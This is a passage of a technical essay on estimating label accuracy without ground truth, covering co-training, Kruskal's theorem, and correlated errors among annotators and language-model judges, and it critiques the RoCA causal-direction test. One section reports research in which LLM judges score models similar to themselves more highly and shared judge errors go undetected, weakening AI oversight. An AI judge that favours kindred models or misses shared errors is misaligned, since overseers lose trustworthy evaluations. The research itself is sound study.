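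That check is encouraging but limited, because the 362 patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second population and the culture results can't reveal false positives. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests measured a skin reaction on the arm. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), from veterinary medicine, lists equal error rates across populations as a separate assumption of this approach. This assumption plays the same role as class-conditional noise, in that the population may change how common the disease is but not how a sick person tests.

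### Two views of a web page

Part of the evidence about an example can also act as a labeller. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, classified university web pages as course home pages or other pages, using two views of each page, the words on it and the words in links pointing to it. They assumed that either view was enough to determine the class, and that the views were independent given the class.

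Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, as in their data, and the word "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, 66% of which are course pages. Using the word as a label would miss 70% of the course pages and wrongly flag 4.4% of the others. But the independence assumption means that, among course pages, those with the word have the same kinds of links as those without it. For a classifier that uses only the links, the word is therefore a label with class-conditional noise.

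Write p for the share of course pages, c for the share of pages with the word, and q for the share of course pages among those. The two flip rates then add up to

1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

This is 0.74 in the example and below one whenever the word is even slightly more common on course pages. Blum and Mitchell prove that if the link-based classifier can be learned from randomly corrupted labels, such a weak clue and enough unlabelled pages lead to arbitrarily high accuracy. This works because the independence assumption lets one view serve as a noisy labeller for the other.

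In their experiment, two classifiers, one per view, started with 12 labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to the shared training set. Combining the two classifiers gave an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% without the unlabelled pages. Always answering "not a course page" would have given an error rate of 22%. The link classifier's own error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. These results are averages over five random splits of a single dataset of 1,051 pages.

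Blum and Mitchell doubted their own independence assumption, though it seems plausible because different people write a page and the links to it. They pointed out that their theorem can be read as evidence against the assumption, since the theorem implies that unlabelled pages nearly determine the classes by themselves. Pages differ in many ways besides whether they are course pages. If a page is about robotics, both its text and the links to it will probably mention robots. The link's author may also have read the page, which adds an arrow from one view to the other.

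### Kruskal's condition

How good do three labellers have to be when there are more than two classes? Give each labeller a matrix with one row per true class, listing how often that class gets each response. If the responses are independent given the class, the probability of any combination is

P(L₁ = u, L₂ = v, L₃ = w) = Σᵢ P(Y = i) · P(L₁ = u | i) · P(L₂ = v | i) · P(L₃ = w | i)

In the 1970s Joseph Kruskal proved when such a three-way table can be taken apart in only one way. The condition uses what is now called the Kruskal rank of a matrix, the largest number I for which every set of I rows is linearly independent, so that no row in the set is a blend of the others. For r classes, the decomposition is unique up to renaming the classes if

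I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two classes, the three labellers' ranks must sum to at least 6, so each labeller needs a rank of 2, meaning that each responds differently to 5s and 8s. With ten digits, the sum must be at least 22. Two labellers whose ten rows are all linearly independent contribute 20, so the third needs a rank of only 2. The third labeller might only record whether a digit looks round or angular, as long as no two digits get the answer "round" equally often.

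If 5 and 8 did get it equally often, the rank would drop to 1. Only two labellers would then be left to tell those digits apart, which is not enough, because a two-way table of responses never has a unique decomposition when there are at least two classes, as Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) recall in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*.

Kruskal's theorem applies to latent-class models, in which a hidden class explains the relationships among several observed variables. More than three labellers can be merged into three groups, each acting as one labeller with more possible responses. For yes-or-no labellers and r classes, the result requires 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 labellers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ten digits, this means nine labellers, split into two groups of four, each with 16 possible answer patterns, and one labeller left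 over. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) uses the same grouping for labellers who only narrow down the class.

Counting equations and unknowns, as in Hui and Walter's case, is not always enough to show that the unknowns can be recovered. Allman and colleagues describe a model with three classes and four yes-or-no variables where the data give 15 equations for 14 unknowns, yet there are infinitely many solutions. Their own guarantee is "generic", which means that it can fail for special values of the error rates, but the probability of picking such values at random is zero.

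### Measurements instead of labels

A view can also be a continuous measurement. *Nonparametric Estimation of Component Distributions in a Multivariate Mixture* (Hall and Zhou, 2003) studies medical tests with numerical results when nobody knows who has the disease. It assumes that there are two classes and that the test results are independent given the class, but nothing about the shape of the distributions. Two tests leave infinitely many solutions, with two free parameters. Three or more tests identify the share of sick people and the distribution of each test's results in each class, up to swapping the two class names, as long as every pair of tests is statistically dependent in the whole population.

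Independence between the views removes the need for the assumptions about shape that a single set of inputs required. Allman and colleagues extend the result to any known number of classes, provided that within each view, no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. Each view can consist of many measurements that depend on each other, because only the separate views have to be independent. Kwon and Mbakop (2019) note in *Estimation of the Number of Components of Non-Parametric Multivariate Finite Mixture Models* that three or more views also identify the number of classes under a similar condition, so it need not be known in advance, and they develop an estimator for it.

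### Three noisy labels for every input

All these results give a labeller the same error rates for every item of a class. Liu and colleagues apply Kruskal's theorem to a single input x, which allows the transition matrix T(x) to differ from one photograph to the next. They assume that:

- x receives several noisy labels, all drawn with the same matrix T(x)
- the labels are independent given both the input and the true label
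- the labels are informative, meaning that the rows of T(x) for the classes possible at x are linearly independent

Under these assumptions, they prove that three labels are both sufficient and necessary to identify T(x) whenever the number of possible classes, K, is at least 2. To prove sufficiency, they hold x fixed and treat the true label as the hidden class, with the clean posterior as its distribution. The three labels share the same matrix, which has rank K, so Kruskal's condition becomes 3K ≥ 2K + 2, which is true whenever K is at least 2.

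Two labels per example can be too few, because different explanations can fit the same data. In one explanation, 70% of the true labels are 8 and annotators misread 20% of 8s and 20% of 5s. In the other, 80% are 8 and annotators misread 24.2% of 8s and 7% of 5s. Up to rounding, both predict that a label reads 8 with probability 62% and that two labels both read 8 with probability 46%. A third label would distinguish them, because all three labels read 8 with probability 36.1% under the first explanation and 34.8% under the second.

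The theorem assumes that the learner knows the joint distribution of three labels at x, but three actual labels are a single draw from that distribution. For a gap of 1.2 percentage points to be twice its standard error, the learner would need about 6,000 sets of three labels for one photograph. Any practical method therefore has to combine information from different inputs.

### Borrowing labels from neighbours

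Most datasets have one label per input, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the labels of an input's two nearest neighbours as its second and third labels. This requires the three inputs to share a true label and a transition matrix. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) turns the idea into an estimator that doesn't need anchor points. The estimator counts how often each label, pair of labels and triple of labels occurs among neighbours across the dataset, then looks for the class frequencies and transition matrix that reproduce these counts.

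Neighbours often share a class. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which this was true of more than 99% of examples when similarity was measured using a network trained on correct labels, and of around 80% with weaker networks. A learner with only noisy labels is more likely to have a weaker network.

The assumption is hardest to defend for ambiguous inputs. Two blurred photographs can look identical although one shows a 5 and the other an 8. Liu and colleagues assume that each group of three neighbours shares a single randomly drawn true label. This doesn't hold for house numbers, because every house has its own plate. If the plates vary independently, so do the labels of the three neighbours, and their joint distribution adds no information to the noisy posterior that one label already gives.

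Features of the input can also serve as labellers. Liu and colleagues prove that one informative noisy label is enough if the inputs share a transition matrix and have at least as many suitable features as there are classes. The features must be independent given the true label, and each feature's distribution must differ between any two classes. Ten digits would require ten such features, or 39 if the inputs fall into two groups with different matrices and the learner doesn't know which inputs belong to which group.

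The anticausal graph would matter most here, because features can be separate effects of the digit. But the font also affects the photograph, so features that depend on the font are related even among photographs of the same digit. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) uses an image's labels for other categories as the extra labellers, and these similarly have to be independent given whether the category of interest is present.

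In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels wrong, Liu and colleagues estimated the transition matrix using the neighbour method with each of three sets of features. The average error per entry was 14.5 percentage points with features from a network trained on slightly noisy labels, 4.4 with features learned without labels, and 3.7 with features designed to be "disentangled", or separate from one another. They take this as support for their theorem. However, the estimator used the features only to find neighbours, so better neighbours alone may explain the improvement.

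### Annotators who see the same photograph

The three people on the street each looked at the plate itself, but annotators usually look at the same photograph of it. Their labels are then effects of X, and the graph implies that they are independent given X, whatever Y is. This seems to be the independence that Liu and colleagues assume, but their condition on Kruskal ranks fails. As shown earlier, the rows of T(x) are identical for such annotators, so their labels for an ambiguous photograph are not informative about Y. Each matrix has Kruskal rank 1, so the three ranks add up to 3 instead of the required 6.

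Suppose each annotator independently calls a blurred photograph an 8 with probability 0.7, whatever digit it shows. Three annotators all record an 8 with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the probability of every other combination is also a product of the individual probabilities. More annotators would reveal nothing beyond the 0.7. A method that assumes the labels are informative can fit these independent labels only by giving the photograph a single possible class. It would therefore report a certain 8 with a flip rate of 30%, even if half of such photographs show a 5.

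Allman and colleagues' result that exceptions have zero probability doesn't apply here. The causal structure puts the error rates exactly on an exception, so they are not a random pick from all possible rates. Three annotators with separate outside knowledge, such as an address register, a delivery record and a memory of the street, would avoid the problem.

### Why pooling changes the result

Across many photographs, the labels of such annotators are informative again, because clear photographs mostly get the right label. The three-labeller formula may then apply, but only if the labels are independent given Y *across all the photographs of a digit*. The graph doesn't guarantee this, because in the chain from plate to photograph to labels, the labels are independent given the photograph, which varies in the pooled data.

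The condition sometimes holds. If every photograph is clear and each annotator hits the wrong key 10% of the time, the errors don't depend on the photograph, and the formula gives the correct accuracy of 90%.

Suppose instead that half the photographs of each digit are sharp and every annotator reads them correctly, while the other half are so blurred that every annotator guesses. Each annotator is right 75% of the time. The product of two labels averages 1 on the sharp photographs and 0 on the blurred ones, or 0.5 overall. The formula gives √(0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5), or about 0.71, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85%. This estimate is too high because the annotators succeed on the same photographs.

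If all annotators respond to photographs in the same way, their labels are independent given Y only when the probability of each label is the same for every photograph of the same digit. This condition is called class-conditional noise, and Wei and colleagues tested and rejected it for their crowd workers. Their data have three labels per picture, as these methods require, but the three workers saw the same picture, so their labels may not be independent given Y.

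Sorting the photographs by difficulty and pooling within each group would remove the overestimate in the example. Among the sharp photographs, the formula would correctly give 100%. Among the blurred ones, all the products would average zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

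## What happens when labellers share their errors?

The three-labeller formula estimates accuracy from agreement, so agreement with any other cause distorts the estimate. Labellers may agree because they all make the same mistake on a hard item, or because two of them learned the same wrong rule.

### Two ways to mislead the formula

The formula overestimated accuracy when half the photographs were sharp and half were unreadable, and it also does so in milder cases. Suppose three labellers each label 95% of the photographs correctly in an easy half and 55% in a hard half, with independent errors within each half. The average product of two labels is 0.41, so the formula gives √0.41, or about 0.64. This corresponds to an accuracy of 82%, but the true accuracy is 75%.

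The formula also makes unanimous labels look too trustworthy. If all three labellers record an 8, the formula uses their 82% accuracy to calculate a 99% probability that the digit is an 8. The real probability is 92%, because all three are wrong on 9% of the hard photographs.

The formula can also rank labellers in the wrong order. Take the earlier labellers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and let the last two share some errors, so that both are wrong about 9% of the plates instead of 6%. Their average product rises from 0.24 to 0.36, and the formula gives

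a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.36) ≈ 0.65

a₂ = √(0.48 × 0.36 / 0.32) ≈ 0.73

a₃ = √(0.32 × 0.36 / 0.48) ≈ 0.49

These values correspond to accuracies of about 83%, 87% and 74%, so the best labeller now ranks second. If that labeller records an 8 and the other two record a 5, the estimated probability of an 8 is 20%, while the true probability is 58%.

This takes very little dependence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two labellers with error rates p₁ and p₂ are both wrong as

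p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is zero for independent errors and one if the two labellers err on exactly the same items. In the example, ρ is only 0.16.

### Shared errors among people

Two accurate people are usually both right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of whether they share mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency. It takes the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected from independent observers with the same accuracies, and divides by the largest possible difference. A score of zero means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance.

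*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) applied the measure to children and adults who classified distorted images. Error consistency between people of different age groups averaged 0.361, compared with 0.127 between people and neural networks. In one test, people's errors overlapped more as added random specks made the images harder to classify. Human labels therefore seem to be least independent on the hardest images, where they are also least reliable.

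Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates what this costs, using sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The measure is the effective number of labellers,

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

which is how many independent labellers would give an equally precise average. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew the ten at random from the pooled labels for each item, so this figure captures items that are hard for everyone but not two particular people who share a habit. The reference answer was also the majority view of the same 100 people, so an error that most of them made would count as correct.

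### Shared errors among language models

Developers now often use language models to judge other models' answers, and they may combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes in two sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

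Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common might agree more often than the random baseline. This agreement is still dependence given the true label, and it distorts the formula's results just as much. Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when different companies built them. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched, and more accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors.

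A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model was more accurate, by 51% to 41%. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

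Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. Their three strongest judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table compares Hossain et al.'s panels with Kohli's.

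| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three strong models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six strong and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A higher effective number does not guarantee better decisions. The majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which model that was.

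Difficulty seems to explain only part of the overlap. Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them, and this measure of difficulty accounted for about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small models did, and adjusting for it left the correlation between strong models almost unchanged on their main dataset. Both tests measure difficulty using other labellers, so neither rules out that some of the overlap comes from items that are hard specifically for strong language models.

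### Dependence that the labels reveal

With three labellers and two equally common classes, the labels cannot expose either failure. The formula's wrong accuracies reproduce the frequency of every combination of labels exactly. A fourth labeller makes a check possible. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time and shares no errors with the others. Write rᵢⱼ for the average product of two labellers' labels. If all four were independent, the three ways of splitting them into pairs would give the same result, but here they give

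r₁₂ · r₃₄ = 0.48 × 0.24 ≈ 0.115

r₁₃ · r₂₄ = 0.32 × 0.36 ≈ 0.115

r₁₄ · r₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.36 ≈ 0.173

The last product is too high, so some labellers must share errors. They could be labellers 2 and 3 or labellers 1 and 4. Both explanations fit every combination of the four labels equally well, but they imply different accuracies. A fifth independent labeller would show which pair shares errors, provided that only one pair does.

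Medical researchers face the same ambiguity when they evaluate diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which had correlated results among sick people. Across 504 settings with 1,000 datasets each, a standard check based on the test results alone flagged the correct pair 12% of the time and the two independent tests 65% of the time. A model that assumes independence tends to attribute the highest agreement between any two tests to accuracy, so the misfit appears elsewhere. The model's estimate of the share of sick people the correlated tests detect was typically about 9 percentage points too high. The check worked well mainly when the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones.

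*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes estimating the accuracies from each trio of four classifiers and checking whether the estimates match. In the example with shared errors, they differ, with labeller 1 at 83% in one trio and 90% in the other two. But if four labellers all find the same half of the photographs hard, every trio gives 82%, so the estimates match even though they are all wrong. Counting how often all four agree would reveal this problem, because they agree on 47.4% of the photographs, while independent labellers with 82% accuracy would agree on 45.4%.

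### Dependence that no number of labels reveals

Even after discovering that half the photographs are hard, the learner could not determine the labellers' accuracy. If labellers were right about 45% of the hard photographs instead of 55%, their overall accuracy would be 70% instead of 75%, but the distribution of labels would be the same, because swapping the true 5s and 8s in that half leaves the recorded labels unchanged. Determining the accuracy therefore requires assuming that labellers do better than chance on the hard photographs too, not just on average.

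An error source that all labellers share is worse still. Suppose everyone copies from the same register, which has the right digit for 80% of the houses, and each person copies correctly 90% of the time. Their labels are independent given the *register's* digit, so they pass every check described above, and the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Combining the labels of a million copyists would recover the register perfectly, but the result would still be wrong for 20% of the houses.

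*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for judges that give numerical scores. An error that all the judges share does not affect how much they disagree, so identifying it from their scores requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

Logic can supply some of that outside evidence. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, even if we don't know which claim is true. The researchers tested 15 models on five datasets. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The method misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because neither model contradicts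 itself. Training a model to avoid contradicting itself would therefore make the method less useful without necessarily reducing the model's mistakes.

### Modelling the dependence

If labellers share errors because some items are hard, a learner can let each labeller's accuracy vary with the item. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) models the recorded label as depending on both the true label and the input, and assumes that a simple formula, logistic regression, links the input to the true label. This helps if the input's features show which items are hard and the formula is roughly right. Medical models often give each patient a hidden random effect instead, as *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes. This requires assumptions about how that effect is distributed and how it changes the test results.

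A learner can group labellers that copy from a common source. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) places a layer of hidden variables between the true label and the labellers. Each group of labellers makes noisy copies of one hidden variable, and the hidden variables are independent given the true label. To find the groups, the learner compares products of covariances, like those in the four-labeller example, across all sets of four labellers. It then estimates each group's hidden variable and treats these variables as the independent labellers.

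Jaffe and colleagues tested the grouping method on more than 100 programs that look for cancer mutations in DNA. On three datasets, the average error was 2.8%, 4.0% and 4.3% for a majority vote, 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumes the programs err independently, and 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8% for the grouping method. They note that the method needs several groups because, with only one, the hidden variable could be the true label itself, and the data cannot distinguish the true label from a common source of error.

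Weak supervision, which combines labels from simple programs such as keyword rules, can also learn the dependence structure. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* assumes independence in its model but notes that methods exist for learning specific kinds of dependence from unlabelled data. These methods have to assume that most pairs of labellers are independent or that the dependence has a simple form, because if every pair could have its own amount of dependence, there would be more unknowns than pairwise agreement rates.

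In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give each pair of judges a number for how strongly they tend to vote together. If these numbers are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for this dependence. If they differ, the amount of agreement between judges is also evidence about the class. In an extreme case, every judge votes like a coin toss whatever the class, but the judges tend to vote alike only in class 1. Someone who knew this could identify the class almost perfectly from many judges' votes, while a method that assumed independence would do no better than guessing. They report better results than the classical methods on three real tasks, with six language models as judges.

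A more elaborate model cannot add information that the votes lack. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%). Still, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* finds that a model that wrongly assumes independence is better than treating a single imperfect test as the truth, and that allowing for dependence reduces precision only slightly.

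### Three independent groups of views

In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, Steinhardt and Liang (2016) aim to estimate a trained classifier's average loss on new, unlabelled data, even if those data look very different from the training data. They divide an input into three groups of measurements that are independent given the true label, like the views in Allman and colleagues' result.

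The classifier's loss has to split into a part that doesn't involve the true label and three parts that do, one for each group. For each group v, they define a table

(M_v)ᵢⱼ = E[f_v(x_v, i) | Y = j]

where f_v measures how strongly that group's measurements favour class i. The averages of these scores, and of their products across two and three groups, are observable and depend only on the three tables and the class frequencies. If each table's columns are linearly independent, solving these equations recovers everything up to the names of the classes. The method then chooses the names that make the loss smallest, which is correct if the classifier is at least right on average about which class is which.

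This assumption would also fail if some images were harder to label than others, or if people wrote 4s in different styles. Steinhardt and Liang therefore allow a finer hidden variable, such as the digit together with its style, and require independence only given that variable. Each group must then distinguish all the finer classes. Two digits with two levels of difficulty make four classes, so three yes-or-no labellers cannot meet this requirement.

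Their experiment used handwritten digits constructed to meet the assumption. They made each image from three images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. Their estimates of the loss stayed accurate as they progressively dimmed the test images. This result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that natural images have three such groups. They call the three-view assumption the "most restrictive part" of their framework and leave partly dependent views as an open question.

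### A small set of verified labels

Checking a random sample of plates in person would avoid most of these problems. With 100 verified digits, the estimated accuracy of the labeller who is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is usually enough to show that the formula's 83% is too low. The same sample also shows how often two labellers are wrong together, including errors that all of them share.

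Verified labels can be used to measure the dependence between judges' errors, but they don't remove it. When Kohli used the reference answers to weight each judge by accuracy, the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Hossain and colleagues use about 100 trusted examples to choose between a majority vote and rules that discount overlapping judges. On each of eight datasets about factual accuracy, their method chose the majority vote. Kohli also cites a 2025 theorem by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, which shows that no correction method can cut the number of verified labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

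The verification must not share the labellers' errors either. Visiting the house satisfies this, but asking another person to look at the same blurred photograph does not. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) tries to estimate how much error the supposedly verified labels share with the judges by assuming that a single common factor produces all the shared error, which it calls a "load-bearing and untestable" assumption.

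## Can data show whether labels cause inputs?

Yao, Gong and colleagues argue that semi-supervised methods help only when labels cause inputs. If they are right, it is useful to know the causal direction before choosing a method, but a single set of inputs and labels can't reveal it without further assumptions. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* shows that for a model in which X causes Y, one can construct another with the same joint distribution in which Y causes X. The two models differ only in what would happen if someone intervened, for example by editing a photograph.

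Yao, Zhou and colleagues use the independent mechanisms principle as the further assumption. Their test, RoCA (for "robust causal and anticausal"), checks whether clusters of inputs help predict the labels. They reason that if inputs cause labels, the distribution of the inputs contains no information about the labels, so the clusters should predict them no better than random guesses. They use recorded labels in place of true ones, arguing that annotators learned the task from correct labels.

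### How the test works

1. Group the inputs into as many clusters as there are classes, without using the labels.
2. Give each cluster a different class name, choosing the names that match as many recorded labels as possible.
3. Change some of the recorded labels at random. A label is equally likely to change to any other class, and inputs with larger values have higher rates of change.
4. Measure how often the changed labels disagree with the names of their clusters.
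5. Do this for 20 noise levels between 0 and 50%, and fit a straight line to the results.
6. Repeat the noise and the line-fitting 30 times, and test whether the average slope is zero.

RoCA calls the dataset anticausal if the slope differs significantly from zero, and causal otherwise. The idea is that noise can't make a random guess worse. With ten classes, a random guess is wrong 90% of the time before and after noise changes the labels. But if the clusters match the labels well, noise increases the disagreement between them.

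The paper illustrates this with a cluster named "1" that contains two regions, which we can take to be equally large. In the causal version, half of the labels in each region are 1, so the name is wrong 50% of the time. Changing 40% of the labels in one region and 20% in the other leaves this at 50%. In the anticausal version, all labels in the first region are 0 and all labels in the second are 1. The name is again wrong half the time, but after the same changes it is wrong for 60% of the first region and 20% of the second, or 40% overall. (The paper gives 30%, which doesn't follow from its own flip rates.)

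A theorem covers the general case. Let R(x) be the probability that the recorded label of input x differs from its cluster's name, ρ(x) the rate at which the test changes that label, and C the number of classes. The noise then changes the average disagreement by

E[(1 − C · R(x) / (C − 1)) · ρ(x)]

Yao, Zhou and colleagues conclude that this is never zero for anticausal data, because the clusters are not random guesses. But positive and negative terms can cancel. In the example, changing 30% of the labels in each region would leave the disagreement at 50%, so the noise has to vary between inputs.

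### Do clusters guess at random when inputs cause labels?

The other theorem is that if inputs cause labels, the disagreement stays the same at every noise level, apart from sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. Its proof assumes that in this case the clusters predict the true labels no better than chance. The rest of the proof is the algebra behind the formula above, which holds in either causal direction. The test's ability to detect causal direction therefore depends entirely on that assumption, and it's easy to find cases where the assumption is false.

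Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over two clusters, from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3, and a rule labels each input by its sign. The inputs cause the labels, since the rule computes each label from its input. But the clusters match the labels perfectly, so disagreement between the two rises one for one with the noise, and RoCA classifies the data as anticausal.

Clusters can match most of the labels even when someone chooses the boundary without looking at the inputs. This answers the possible objection that a boundary in the gap between the clumps is a coincidence of the kind that the independent mechanisms principle excludes. If they pick it at random between −3 and 3, it falls in the gap a third of the time. If it falls at 2, it cuts the right-hand clump in half, and the clusters still match 75% of the labels. The average match over all boundaries is 83%. Even without clumps, if the inputs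 are spread evenly from −3 to 3 and the clustering method cuts them in the middle, the two halves match 75% of the labels on average.

The clusters beat chance because their names come from the labels. The principle implies that nobody could predict the boundary from the inputs alone. But once the labels supply the names, any rule that tends to give nearby inputs the same label will usually produce a good match. Yao, Zhou and colleagues notice a version of this problem when they use more clusters than classes. In the extreme case, every input is its own cluster and every name is correct. They therefore use as many clusters as classes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

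Some causal rules pass the test. If the rule assigned the label 1 to inputs more than 2 away from zero, each clump would contain equal numbers of both labels, so the line would be flat and the verdict would be right, even though the labels are completely predictable from the inputs.

### Results on 22 datasets

Yao, Zhou and colleagues tested RoCA on 19 non-image datasets and three image datasets. They used ten versions of each non-image dataset, one with the original labels and nine with different artificial errors. RoCA gave the right answer for 96.2% of the versions of the 13 anticausal datasets, but only 51.6% of the versions of the six causal ones.

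| Causal dataset | Input | Label | Examples | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynCausal | Five random numbers | Class computed from them | 20,000 | 10 of 10 |
| KrKp | Chess position | Whether White can win | 3,196 | 10 of 10 |
| Splice | DNA sequence | Type of splice site | 3,190 | 5 of 10 |
| Pair0070 | Face, on a scale from female to male | A person's answer, "male" or "female" | 4,499 | 5 of 10 |
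| Secstr | Amino acids | Structure they form | 83,680 | 1 of 10 |
| Pair0071 | Symptoms | An expert's diagnosis | 120 | 0 of 10 |

RoCA therefore returns a verdict of "anticausal" 96.2% of the time when the data are anticausal and 48.4% of the time when they are causal. Because this verdict is only about twice as likely for anticausal data as for causal data, someone who thought both directions equally likely should raise their probability that the data are anticausal from 50% to about 67%. A verdict of "causal" would be much stronger evidence. It is about 13 times as likely for causal data as for anticausal data, and would raise the probability that the data are causal from 50% to 93%.

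Even these figures are rough, because ten versions of one dataset aren't ten independent tests, and two of the three types of artificial error are identical for datasets with two classes. With the original labels, RoCA was right on two of the six causal datasets. The paper lists another of the six, Pair0070, as anticausal, although its p-value of 0.066 is above the paper's cut-off of 0.05.

The p-values also can't show whether another sample would give the same slope, because the 30 repetitions add new noise to the same labels. If 120 examples, as in Pair0071, were split into two equal clusters and labeled by coin toss, choosing the better of the two ways to name the clusters would give an average disagreement of about 46% instead of 50%, and an upward slope of about 0.07. More repetitions would only make this accidental slope look more certain.

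RoCA classified all the image datasets as anticausal: CIFAR-10, the five sets of human labels in CIFAR-10N, and Clothing1M, which the paper describes as causal. Either RoCA is wrong about Clothing1M or the comparison contains no causal image data. Good image clusters closely match the classes in CIFAR-10, so disagreement between the clusters and the labels must rise with label noise, whether the class causes the image or the image causes the class.

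### When anticausal data look causal

The test can also fail in the other direction if the clusters follow the wrong property, such as font, as in Lowe and colleagues' clusters of house numbers. If every font contained all ten digits equally often, the cluster names would be random guesses, the line would be flat, and RoCA would classify the photographs as causal. A different clustering method might reverse the result, although the causal direction would be the same.

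Label errors are less of a threat, because they shrink the slope in proportion but bring it to zero only when the labels are pure guesses. On an artificial anticausal dataset with two classes, the slope was 0.49 with 10% of the labels wrong, 0.37 with 20% and 0.25 with 30%. The formula predicts almost exactly these values if the clusters match 81% of the true labels. RoCA still detected a slope of about 0.075 with 45% of the labels wrong.

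However, the theorem for causal data holds only if every wrong class is equally likely. With more than two classes, human errors don't meet this condition, since people confuse trucks with cars more often than with frogs. For such errors, Yao, Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating the clean labels first and then applying RoCA. This is little help when the reason for finding the causal direction is to recover the clean labels.

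### Hidden common causes

RoCA assumes that no hidden variable influences both the inputs and the label, but several of the datasets the paper counts as anticausal have such a variable. In Usps, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit determines both the image and a broader class that the learner has to predict. The paper groups such datasets with anticausal ones, as Schölkopf and colleagues did, so a result of "anticausal" can't show that the label itself produced the input.

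A hidden cause may also explain the result for Pair0071, which nearly every method in the comparison classified as anticausal. A medical expert invented the pair's 120 patients to test a diagnostic program. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* treats the symptoms as the cause of the expert's diagnosis. But if the expert thought of a disease first and then made up symptoms to fit it, the imagined disease influenced both the symptoms and the diagnosis. Yao, Zhou and colleagues also suspect a hidden common cause.

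The distinction may not matter for choosing a training method. RoCA measures whether clusters match the recorded labels, and many semi-supervised methods depend on such a match. RoCA could therefore be useful for checking for that match even where it is wrong about the causal direction.

### What other methods need

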